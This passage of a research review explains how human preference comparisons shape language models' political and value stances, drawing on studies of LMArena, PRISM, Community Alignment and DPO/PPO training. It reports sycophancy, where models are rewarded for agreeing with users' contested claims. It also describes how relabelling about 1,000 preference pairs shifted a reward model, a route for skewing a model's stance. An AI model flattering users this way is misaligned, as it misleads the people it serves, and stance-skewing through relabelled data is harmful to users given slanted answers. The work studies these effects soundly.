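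Far fewer comparisons offer a choice of stance. Among the 2,316 answers to LMArena's disputed prompts, Jung and colleagues found 139 that took a position; nearly all the others presented several viewpoints. Only 81 votes with a clear winner involved a position-taking answer, or 6 in every 10,000 votes in the dataset. Annotators in 2022 may have seen one-sided answers more often, because the models of 2025 had already learned to present both sides. Still, the rarity of such votes helps to explain why ordinary preference pairs hardly changed the stances that Bhatia and colleagues tracked.

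The remaining comparisons are also spread over many subjects. *IssueBench* (2025) identified 212 political issues in a pool of 1.77 million real prompts. If LMArena's 1,158 disputed prompts were divided evenly among that many issues, each issue would get five or six votes, and most would get no vote involving an answer that takes a position. In practice, a few popular subjects would get most of the votes and many would get none.

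With so few votes on a subject, each one can greatly affect the result. Changing one vote moves the result by 20 percentage points if there are five votes and by a tenth of a point if there are 1,000. If the public is evenly divided on an issue, five independent votes will still split 4–1 or 5–0 in three cases out of eight. A reward model that learned about the issue from those votes alone would treat a 4–1 split as an 80 per cent preference, and at β = 0.1 the exact solution turns that preference into near-certainty.

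Real reward models don't learn each issue separately, however. Their scores on gun control depend on the five votes about it and also on what they learned about tone, length and hedging from the other 130,000. On an issue with so few votes, those general lessons probably matter more than the votes on the issue itself. A handful of votes would have the most influence if they all favoured the same kind of answer on something that no other comparison addresses. That could easily happen if one prolific annotator, like the few who supplied most of Anthropic's data, has a favourite subject.

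### PRISM: asking people for controversy

Researchers can get more contested material by asking for it. For *The PRISM Alignment Project*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking participants, born in 75 countries, through the research website Prolific in late 2023. The British and American samples roughly matched each country's census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers ran 33 separate national studies and balanced the participant places across regions. The full sample still skewed white, Western and educated.

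Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or represented their values, and two about something on which people in their community, culture or country would disagree. Participants wrote the opening prompt, rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued with the model they had rated highest. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Of these conversations, 38.9 per cent were unguided, 30.7 per cent were guided towards values and 30.4 per cent were guided towards controversy. Four ratings for the same prompt can give six preference pairs, so each opening prompt provides more comparisons than a vote on LMArena.

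Software that groups prompts by similarity of meaning placed 70 per cent of the opening prompts in 22 clusters and left the rest unclustered. The largest cluster is about managing relationships. Others cover abortion, immigration, the Israel–Palestine conflict, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, religion and elections, as well as recipes, travel and popular culture. A cluster needed at least 80 prompts, so the unclustered prompts may include many local controversies that came up too rarely to form one. A finer grouping found small sets of prompts on Scottish independence, indigenous treaty rights in Australia and New Zealand, and Chilean politics.

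The instructions substantially changed the mix of topics. Participants were more likely to raise abortion, gender identity or the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked for something controversial, relationships, job searches or religion when asked for something that mattered to them, and recipes, travel or popular culture when they could ask about anything. Climate change was the only cluster without a significant link to the type of conversation. Since the same people took part in all three types, differences between participants can't explain the contrast. The timing of the study also affected the topics, since prompts about Christmas and that winter's news from Israel and Gaza would have been rarer in another season.

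About 2,400 PRISM conversations began with a request that the participant discuss something controversial. That is twice the number of disputed prompts that Jung and colleagues found on LMArena, although PRISM has only about one seventeenth as many entries as the LMArena dataset. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because PRISM participants decided for themselves what was controversial, and their topics didn't have to be political.

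Participants' characteristics also influenced which topics they raised, even after Kirk and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation. They tested 638 associations between characteristics and topics and found 73 that were significant at a level where chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to raise gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and non-binary participants wrote three times as many of those prompts as their share of the sample would predict. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and less about relationships and finding work. Black participants raised climate change less often than white participants did. Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region. Participants from the Middle East were especially likely to raise the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94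 per cent of them were from Israel, so the result is weak evidence about the region as a whole.

In PRISM, as on LMArena, the person who raises a subject also judges the answers. The separate American sample already gives Americans a large say in PRISM as a whole, and their interest in abortion gives them an even larger say in the comparisons about it. A developer could avoid this added influence by giving every annotator the same prompts, but would then have to choose the subjects itself.

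### What public data can't show about commercial models

Commercial developers' comparisons could cover a quite different mix of topics. Ouyang and colleagues sorted InstructGPT's prompts by type of task, such as brainstorming or summarising, so readers can't tell how many concerned politics. Most developers no longer publish even the size of their preference data, so outside researchers can't use the percentage of political prompts in LMArena or WildChat to calculate how many political comparisons were used to train a current model from Google or OpenAI.

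The share of contested topics in private datasets could plausibly be higher or lower than 1 to 4 per cent. A developer worried about accusations of bias might commission thousands of pairs on elections and abortion, and PRISM suggests that a one-sentence instruction is enough to get such prompts from ordinary people. Another developer might lose many such pairs by filtering out those on which annotators disagree, or might use written rules and judgments by AI systems for contested topics instead. Outsiders cannot work out the mix from a model's behaviour, because two models could give the same even-handed answer about abortion even if one had trained on thousands of comparisons about it and the other on none.

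## What the compared answers differ in and which ones people choose

A comparison can teach a model only about the ways in which the two answers differ. To see this in the Bradley–Terry formula, suppose that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features, such as its length, how much it hedges and how far it favours immigration. If feature $f_j$ has weight $w_j$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j\,[f_j(A)-f_j(B)]\Big)$$

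If a reward model scores answers with a weighted sum of features, and the two answers in every pair favour immigration equally, the weight on that feature doesn't affect which answer the model predicts people will choose. Any weight fits people's choices equally well, however many pairs the dataset has. Real reward models also can't learn a preference about stance from pairs whose answers take the same stance, even though these models aren't weighted sums of named features.

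It matters which answers annotators had to choose between. In most datasets, one or more models write the candidate answers, each sampled independently, and annotators cannot ask for a different one.

### Four answers with the same values

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, measured how narrow that choice is, using two dimensions that political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. One dimension runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

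The researchers prepared three answers to each of 60 everyday prompts, on subjects such as travel and writing. Two answers expressed opposite ends of a value dimension and the third was balanced. For a user struggling with a loss, for instance, one answer might offer the comfort of faith and another might say that healing takes time. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and, for each one, picked a favourite from the three prepared answers and a default answer from the model Llama 3.3.

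A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional or survival one 0. People's average scores clustered around the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. 21 models also answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one. In English, every model's scores fell almost entirely in the combination of secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of the human scores were at least as high on both dimensions as those of the lowest-scoring models. The models leaned less strongly towards these values in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

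The 41 per cent is a rough figure, and the real mismatch may be smaller. About 70 per cent of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so each person's position rests on around 14 choices, or seven per dimension if the prompts were evenly divided. With so few choices, people with identical tastes would still end up in somewhat different positions. The main analysis also left out every choice of the default Llama answer, and some of those choices came from people the models already served well.

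Annotators can choose only among the answers they see, usually four at most. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from one model, 60 to 80 per cent of the sets contained no traditional or survival-minded answer. Averaged across models, only 15 per cent of sets included a traditional answer and 30 per cent a survival-minded one. More random sampling didn't reliably add such answers, because it varied the wording more than the values.

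Sampling more answers would fix this only slowly. If every answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, 15 per cent coverage with four answers would imply a chance of about 4 per cent for each. A developer would then need about 23 answers, more than any annotator will read carefully, to have a 60 per cent chance of getting at least one traditional answer.

### Asking one model for four different answers

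Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to prompt a single model to write all four answers at once and make them "represent diverse values". Because the model writes the four together, including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent and the share with a survival-minded answer to 53 per cent, although the prompt mentioned neither kind. The models could already write such answers but didn't by default, which fits the view that later training mostly selects among existing behaviours.

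To test whether this affects learning, the researchers paired PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidate answers: PRISM's original answers from 21 models, answers sampled independently from one Llama model, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. GPT-4o played an annotator who always prefers one value, such as tradition. They then trained two Llama models on its choices, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models' answers with the original models' answers.

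Models trained on independently sampled candidates expressed the target value better than the originals in little more than half of the comparisons, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. That share rose to about 70 to 90 per cent when the candidates came from one model but were deliberately varied. Varying the candidates also improved training towards secular-rational and self-expression values, because a model can't learn to be more secular from four secular answers with no contrast between them. A judge that applies one value to every pair is far more consistent than real people, so models would probably learn the same thing more slowly from human votes. But the judge was the same in every condition, so only the candidates can explain the difference.

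Meta used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three deliberately varied answers and one default Llama answer. At least ten people compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers, which most earlier datasets didn't allow. Annotators also explained their choice in writing for 44 per cent of the comparisons.

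### Finding the differences without guessing them first

Zhang and colleagues decided in advance which values to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a four-step method to discover from the data how the compared answers differ.

1. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflects its meaning. Subtracting one answer's list from the other's gives a numerical description of how they differ.
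2. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few components, reduces the differences in a dataset to 32 features. A typical pair differs noticeably in about four of them.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in a phrase, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies that phrase to 300 further pairs, and the researchers drop descriptions that don't match the feature.
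4. A logistic regression, which has the same form as the formula at the start of this section, estimates how each feature relates to annotators' choices when the answers are equally long.

The result for each feature is the change in an answer's win rate, in percentage points, when the answer has more of that feature than its rival.

The first three steps don't use the votes, so a developer can run them before paying any annotators. Movva and colleagues compared PRISM and Community Alignment this way. Both projects asked people for conversations about their values, but PRISM's candidate answers differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model answers at all. Those in Community Alignment differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options, or whether they offer practical steps or advice about mindset. PRISM's prompts are more contested, but its answers give people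 less of a choice between values.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets, five of them in detail. Across those five, the features captured on average about two thirds of a trained reward model's advantage over guessing. They captured 77 per cent for PRISM but only 30 per cent for Anthropic's HH-RLHF, so the features listed for HH-RLHF leave out most of what drove its annotators' choices. The effects are also correlations, so people who reject answers with a certain feature may dislike something else that tends to come with it.

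Whether a feature of an answer causes people to choose it or only correlates with their choices matters a great deal for understanding people. It matters less for predicting a model, because a reward model can learn a correlation as easily as a cause. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a forum post on how values change during training, reports a finding by the AI company Goodfire that the features favoured in a DPO dataset correlated with the changes in behaviour after training on it.

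### Opinions, neutrality and refusals in PRISM

PRISM is the most useful of the seven datasets for contested topics because its participants set out to discuss them. These are some of the effects Movva and colleagues found in it.

| What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gives an informative answer of several sentences instead of refusing or replying briefly | +44 |
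| Addresses a prompt about abortion with substantive information | +11 |
| Keeps a neutral, formal tone without partisan language | +9 |
| Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Declines to express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Lacks substantive information on Israel and Palestine | −18 |

Movva and colleagues interpret this as a preference for balanced answers that engage with the subject. By these figures, declining to give an opinion reduces an answer's chances of being chosen more than giving a firm one does. Training on PRISM would therefore encourage a model to discuss abortion in some detail without emphasizing any view of its own.

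The full list of features is less consistent. One feature, described as avoiding personal opinions and using a neutral, informational tone, has an effect of −8, which seems to contradict the +9 for neutrality. Failing to present both sides' arguments has no effect. A dozen-word description can't capture every difference between two groups of answers, and some of the neutral answers that lost may have contained very little information. The dislike of non-answers appears in several features and looks well supported, but the evidence that PRISM's participants preferred neutrality to opinion is weaker.

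An average can also hide people who want opposite things. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the PRISM paper, mentions participants who wanted an "anti-woke" model that would argue with them and others who favoured neutrality. The models people liked also varied with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

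Kirk and colleagues also ran a simpler analysis of refusals, in which they searched 30,049 answers to opening prompts for seven surface features and estimated how each related to the participant's rating on a scale of 1 to 100. A refusal phrase such as "I cannot engage with" was associated with a rating 9.0 points lower, and a disclaimer such as "As an AI language model" with a rating only 2.3 points lower. Numbered or bulleted lists were associated with ratings 7.2 points higher, line breaks with ratings 10.8 points lower, and each extra 100 characters with ratings 2.7 points higher.

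Together, the seven features explained less than 6 per cent of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.056). That doesn't make the refusal estimate wrong, because only 9 per cent of conversations included a refusal, and something so rare can't explain much of the overall variation, however much people dislike it. A bigger worry is that the analysis didn't adjust for the participant, the model or the topic. A model that refused often and was also worse in other ways would make refusals look more unpopular than they were. The search also counted "I don't hold personal opinions" as a refusal, even when a full account of the debate followed.

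Kirk and colleagues add that when at least one answer was a refusal, participants chose an answer that wasn't a refusal 73 per cent of the time. We can't tell much from this about whether participants disliked refusals without knowing how many of the answers were refusals in each case. Someone choosing at random among four answers would avoid a refusal 75 per cent of the time if there were one, and 50 per cent of the time if there were two.

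### Datasets that reward opposite behaviour

Among LMArena voters, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found there. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing it lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points.

The LMArena refusals with the highest feature values were mostly appropriate responses to sexual or otherwise toxic requests, and voters overwhelmingly chose the rival answer that complied. This isn't very surprising, because LMArena's visitors had typed the requests themselves and presumably wanted them met, while the job of Anthropic's crowdworkers was to test whether a model would behave badly.

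This conflict bears only indirectly on contested topics, because refusing to write abusive fiction is different from refusing to discuss abortion. Other features are more directly relevant. On LMArena, cautious and noncommittal framing, including disclaimers and attributing views to third parties, had an effect of −21. Giving a definitive answer had an effect of +8 in comments from Reddit, but definitive opinions had an effect of −8 in PRISM. A careful survey of the arguments about immigration might therefore be favored in one dataset and disfavored in another.

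These comparisons use separate features for each dataset, so Movva and colleagues also had a language model label 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets for the same set of features. Several features had opposite effects in different datasets. An informal tone made people more likely to choose a response on LMArena but had the most negative effect of any feature in PRISM. A critical stance that emphasised harms was preferred on Reddit and disfavoured in Community Alignment. Developers often combine several datasets, and standard training doesn't record which dataset each preference came from. Opposing preferences may then cancel out, or the largest dataset may determine what the model learns without anyone having intended it.

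Movva and colleagues also showed that a small number of comparisons can cause a behaviour. They trained a reward model on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions of a benchmark where random guessing scores 25 per cent. It scored 8.9 per cent, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answer. The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. The score rose to 46.2 per cent, and performance on other subjects like mathematics didn't measurably change. The two LMArena releases they drew on contain around 240,000 votes before filtering, but these 1,000 pairs all shifted the reward model in the same direction.

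The experiment changed a reward model's scores for harmful requests. Nobody has shown that relabelling 1,000 votes about abortion would change a model's stance on it as much, but a developer who wanted to try would know how to find the pairs to relabel.

### A false lesson about sustainability

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise environmental sustainability had a change in win rate of −34 points. This may not mean that the annotators didn't care about the environment, since 75 per cent of them described themselves as being in the political centre or on the left, and the pairs of answers they compared suggest a simpler explanation.

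In two comparisons, the rejected answer raised environmental concerns the user hadn't asked about. One user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the rejected one began by saying that sustainability should come first in fashion and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another user wanted to build a first website, and the rejected answer opened with the environmental impact of web hosting. The collection method probably contributed to this, because a model that has to produce four answers with "diverse values" will sometimes bring environmentalism into a question about clothes.

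Politics did play a part, since the strength of the effect varied significantly with annotators' political views and country. Movva and colleagues estimated the average effect and how much it differed between individuals. If individual effects follow a bell curve, as their model assumes, those estimates imply that about one annotator in ten leaned towards the sustainability answers. Still, a dislike of irrelevant advice explains the overall preference against those answers better than a dislike of environmentalism does.

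The stored pairs record only which answer lost, so a reward model could learn to associate mentions of sustainability with rejection from the 13 per cent of pairs where the two answers differ in this feature. If it later scored answers about whether to tax air travel, it might give a lower score to an answer that discusses emissions, although emissions are central to the question. The chat model would then learn to leave them out, and an observer might mistake the result for a right-wing slant that the annotators had introduced.

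The danger is plausible but untested, because Movva and colleagues didn't train a model to see whether it would make this mistake. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the answer, so it could learn to mark an answer down for mentioning sustainability only when the prompt didn't ask about it. It would need enough pairs in which sustainability was relevant to learn this. A developer could add such pairs, or use the annotators' written explanations to tell whether they rejected an answer because it was off topic or because they disagreed with it.

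Other features in Community Alignment carry a similar risk. Giving concrete suggestions without turning the question into an ethical or political critique had an effect of +36, while offering cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details had an effect of −25. These preferences are reasonable for someone planning a holiday, but on a question about euthanasia they would penalise answers that raise the considerations many people think matter most.

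### When the user states a belief

On contested topics, users often include their own view in the question, and annotators may reward an answer for agreeing. Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided early evidence of this in 2023. According to a summary by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, Sharma's team labelled the answers in HH-RLHF for a range of features and found that people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also found that optimising Anthropic's Claude 2 more strongly against a preference model increased some forms of sycophancy. Many researchers came to explain sycophancy as something models learn from human feedback.

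Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested that explanation in 2026. They first assessed the user's claim, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, a distinction earlier work had mostly not made. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, LMArena and Community Alignment, and kept the 41,783 in which the user made a claim. A language model classified each claim as, for instance, valid, invalid or contested, and rated each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In a check on 299 examples, a version of this grader matched the majority of three human judges 92 per cent of the time.

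The table gives the share of pairs in which the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | LMArena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
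| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only slightly preferred answers that agreed with the user, and often did so when the user was right. The chosen answer was also less likely than the rejected one to challenge a valid claim, so part of the apparent preference for agreement is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly corrected. When the researchers counted only unjustified agreement, the gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in LMArena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They conclude that human feedback doesn't simply train models to flatter.

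In all three datasets, the preference for agreement was stronger for contested moral and interpersonal claims than it was overall, and on LMArena it was more than twice as strong. When the user made a contested claim and seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, the preference was about 19 points in HH-RLHF and LMArena. These claims include judgments about relatives and colleagues as well as politics, so the figures don't isolate abortion or immigration. Still, annotators seem to reward agreement where no fact can show that the user is wrong.

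Community Alignment stands out partly because 70 per cent of its answer pairs were tied on agreeableness, compared with 52 per cent in LMArena and 40 per cent in HH-RLHF. But even when the answers differed, annotators chose the more agreeable one only 52 per cent of the time in Community Alignment, compared with about 59 per cent in HH-RLHF and LMArena. Agreement may have appealed less to Community Alignment annotators because many of them responded to prompts that the researchers had supplied, whereas LMArena voters judge replies to their own opinions. Three of the study's authors also helped to build Community Alignment, so an independent replication would be welcome.

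A weak preference in the data can still become a strong tendency in the model. If the answers differed only in agreeableness, and the reference model gave both kinds equally often, a 59 per cent preference for agreeable answers would lead the model to agree 97 per cent of the time under the exact solution at β = 0.1. Real answers differ in many other ways, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the human votes to measure how much of the preference carries over.

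The researchers trained a small Llama model on judgments by another model. Claude wrote scoring guides for 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, which the researchers had picked because a judge applying them was likely to favour agreement. The guide for supportiveness, for example, rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 1,000 training steps, unjustified agreement averaged 39.9 per cent under these guides and 36.9 per cent under guides that favoured the opposite values. The gap is small, and the researchers had chosen values likely to produce one, but it grew steadily during training, and the instructions for writing the guides never mentioned agreeing with the user.

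## Experiments that train on preference pairs

To learn how much of annotators' preferences a model picks up, researchers have to train it on pairs of answers in which an annotator chose one over the other, and compare its answers before and after. In *Value Drifts*, the most thorough experiment of this kind on contested topics, Bhatia and colleagues saved copies of their models at regular intervals during both supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, and measured each copy's stances.

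### How the study measures stances

The test questions come from about 8,100 PRISM prompts that GPT-4o reworded as questions. The researchers kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ: abortion, immigration, climate change, elections, economic and social policy, work, religion, family, the death penalty, racism, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity. They removed questions that didn't involve values and drew 50 at random for each topic, 550 in all.

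Every saved model answered each question five times. GPT-4o assigned each answer probabilities of support, neutrality and opposition, and a model's position on a topic is the average over its 250 answers on that topic. The researchers checked a sample by hand and also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label 25,000 answers. Its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93 per cent of them.

The study uses two measures of change. Drift magnitude is the difference in a stance's probability between the start and end of a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

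### Fine-tuning sets the starting point

Bhatia and colleagues began with four pretrained models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 256,000 examples from WildChat or on 47,000 from Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers that an OpenAI model wrote.

Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration, but they pushed the same model in different directions. The smaller Llama's early rise of 0.38 in neutral answers on immigration came from WildChat. With Alpaca, the rise was only 0.01, and the probability of support went up by 0.15 instead. These shifts match the training examples most similar to the test questions, of which 72 per cent were neutral in WildChat and 67 per cent were supportive in Alpaca.

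The researchers classed 62 per cent of 500 neutral examples from WildChat as refusals to answer and 38 per cent as balanced accounts. They attribute the high share of refusals to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers.

### What ordinary preference pairs changed

The next stage used two public datasets of 60,908 pairs each: a reduced version of HH-RLHF, and UltraFeedback, in which an AI system rather than people rated the answers. The researchers trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). PPO is the reinforcement learning method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and SimPO is a relative of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

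Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this stage caused "minimal to no value drift", but their figures for UltraFeedback are less uniform. Each cell below gives the change in the probability of support, followed by the change in the probability of a neutral answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / −0.05 | +0.07 / −0.13 | +0.11 / −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11 / −0.10 | +0.02 / −0.12 | +0.18 / −0.17 |
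| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.18 | +0.01 / −0.10 | +0.27 / −0.24 |

Ordinary preference pairs changed stances less than WildChat did, and rarely changed them enough to replace one dominant stance with another. Still, a shift of 0.27 on climate is not minimal, and SimPO's shift of 0.18 on immigration is larger than the 0.15 that the researchers present as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca.

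All nine figures for neutral responses fell. One plausible reason is that training on UltraFeedback, whose ratings reward helpfulness and following instructions, discouraged refusals, many of which GPT-4o would have labelled as neutral. A model that learned only to answer the question would then appear to have become more supportive of climate action. The study doesn't test this, but it fits Movva and colleagues' finding that PRISM's participants and LMArena's voters disliked refusals.

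Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to the low value gap in these datasets. They found that the chosen and rejected answers in most pairs had very similar stance probabilities. Ceron and colleagues found that, on nearly every policy issue, the documents in OLMo 3's preference data lean the same way as those in its pretraining and fine-tuning data. Even pairs that express a stance may therefore repeat what the model has already learned, which could also help explain the small shifts.

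### Pairs with opposite stances

To test the value-gap explanation, the researchers built preference pairs whose answers differed in stance. They took 9,453 prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF that related to the 11 topics and had a large Qwen model answer each one twice, once as a strong supporter of a position and once as a strong opponent. For "What can we do to fight climate change?", the supporter lists effective strategies, while the opponent warns of job losses and higher living costs. One condition always used the supportive answer as the chosen response, and the other always used the opposing answer.

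For the small Llama model trained on WildChat, the immigration results differed sharply by algorithm. When the pairs favoured support, PPO left the probability of support unchanged, while DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15. When the pairs favoured opposition, the probability of opposition rose by 0.08 with PPO, 0.46 with DPO and 0.02 with SimPO. The next table gives the paper's figures for the favoured stance, averaged over all 11 topics.

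| Algorithm | Llama, pairs favour support | Llama, pairs favour opposition | Qwen, pairs favour support | Qwen, pairs favour opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

These averages probably understate the change on some topics, because the labels don't always fit the answers. On the topic of family, the "opposing" answers defended traditional families, but GPT-4o had to judge whether an answer supported "family and relationship values". It could easily have counted praise for traditional marriage as support.

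DPO's large effect is the easiest to explain. DPO raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, whether or not the model would have written either. The training data supplies thousands of arguments against immigration, so the model doesn't have to generate one itself.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO strengthens a stance the model already takes but moves it only part of the way towards one it rarely takes, because the reference model limits the change. Qwen fits this description. On immigration, its probability of support rose by 0.56 when trained towards support, but its probability of opposition rose by only 0.16 when trained towards opposition. The Llama model fits less well, since it had mostly given neutral answers on abortion, yet DPO raised its probability of opposition by 0.90. The theory doesn't predict partial shifts either. If every pair favours the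 same stance, the Bradley–Terry model puts no upper limit on that stance's reward lead, and the exact solution moves all the probability to it, however rare it was initially. Partial shifts therefore suggest that training ended before the model reached the optimum.

PPO's near-zero effect is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the penalty for leaving the reference model, and in a further test a weaker penalty did allow larger shifts. But DPO has the same penalty, and its strength, β, was set at 0.1 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so PPO should have been able to move further. PPO also differs from DPO in that it learns only from answers the model itself writes. After fine-tuning on WildChat, the model writes mostly neutral answers, but the reward model was trained to tell support from opposition, with no neutral answers for comparison, so its scores may have given PPO little useful signal.

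The results for models that began with Alpaca support this reading. PPO raised the probability of opposition by 0.36 on average when the pairs favoured it, and by 0.54 on economic policy, while DPO raised it by only 0.27 on average. Those models took sides more often, so PPO had more responses with a stance to reinforce. (The paper prints identical magnitudes for the Alpaca versions of Llama and Qwen, probably a copying error, so it isn't clear which model they describe.) Whatever the reason, PPO doesn't preserve stances in general.

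SimPO replaces the comparison with a reference model by a fixed target. It adjusts the model to make the recorded choices probable under

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and γ (gamma) is the lead that the chosen answer should have. With the study's settings, β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the chosen answer reaches the target once its tokens are on average about 28 per cent more probable than the rejected answer's. Bhatia and colleagues argue that the pressure to change fades quickly beyond that point, so SimPO stops early. DPO's pressure fades in a similar way as its two answers move apart, however, and changing γ made little difference to the results.

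Differences in learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model, may explain much of the contrast between the algorithms. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO. The researchers used settings recommended in earlier work, so they compared three typical training setups fairly but didn't isolate the effect of the algorithms themselves.

The value gap explains DPO's results well, since DPO's effect on support for immigration rose from 0.02 with ordinary pairs to 0.53 with opposed ones. But it doesn't explain PPO's results. On climate, PPO raised support by 0.20 with UltraFeedback and by only 0.05 with the opposed pairs, assuming both figures describe the WildChat version of Llama, as the paper's text implies. UltraFeedback is more than six times as large, so training on it took more steps. Because PPO changes the model slowly, those extra steps may have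 mattered more than the content of the pairs.

### Party manifestos in five languages

Political parties publish plenty of text that clearly differs in values. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) drew 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language election manifestos. Each statement appeared in two prompts asking whether the model agreed, one for each order of the answer options, which made 20,000 examples. In the left-wing dataset, the chosen answer agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones. The right-wing dataset reversed this. Since agreement was the chosen answer exactly half the time, a model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything.

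Researchers trained Phi-3.5 (3 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with DPO and then asked them about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. On most policy issues, the models moved in the intended direction. They moved about as much in German, French, Spanish and Italian as in English, although all the training data was in English. The researchers can't say whether this happens because the models rely on English internally or because all their languages share the same concepts. Either way, the judgments of English-speaking annotators could influence answers to people who never use the model in English.

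The test closely resembled the training, since both used the same templates to ask for agreement or disagreement, so Weeber and colleagues also had the models write short opinionated statements on subjects such as privatisation and policing. The models trained on right-wing answers leaned left the least and those trained on left-wing answers the most, but almost all of them, including the right-trained ones, still leaned left. Twenty thousand training examples changed the models' written statements much less than their agree-or-disagree answers.

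The shift was weaker with a second pair of datasets, which used a standard left–right classification of manifesto sentences instead of labels matched to the eight policy issues in the test. The authors suspect that too many of those sentences concerned unrelated topics.

### Survey answers, and a fairer comparison with fine-tuning

*Value Drifts* uses different data for fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so its results can't show which method changes stances more when the content is the same. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*. They turned questions from American opinion surveys into ordinary chat prompts and had a model write an answer defending each survey option. In a group's training data, the chosen answer defended the option that most members of the group had picked, and the rejected answer defended another. This gave 28,170 pairs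 each for Democrats and Republicans, from 939 questions.

The researchers trained four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for each of 13 groups, including groups defined by gender, education and income. They trained one version on the chosen answers alone, using supervised fine-tuning, and another on the full pairs, using DPO. They then tested which prepared answer to each new question the models assigned the highest probability. DPO brought the model closer to its group than supervised fine-tuning did in 83 per cent of cases. Where two groups' most common answers differed, the models matched a given group 29 per cent of the time before this training, 38 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 41 per cent after DPO.

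When example answers and pairs express the same stances, pairs can have the larger effect. Fine-tuning had the larger effect in *Value Drifts* at least partly because of what the public datasets contain. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to argue for political parties. It used DPO after fine-tuning because, it argues, imitating example answers leaves the model's underlying habit of neutrality intact, while DPO can penalise neutral answers directly.

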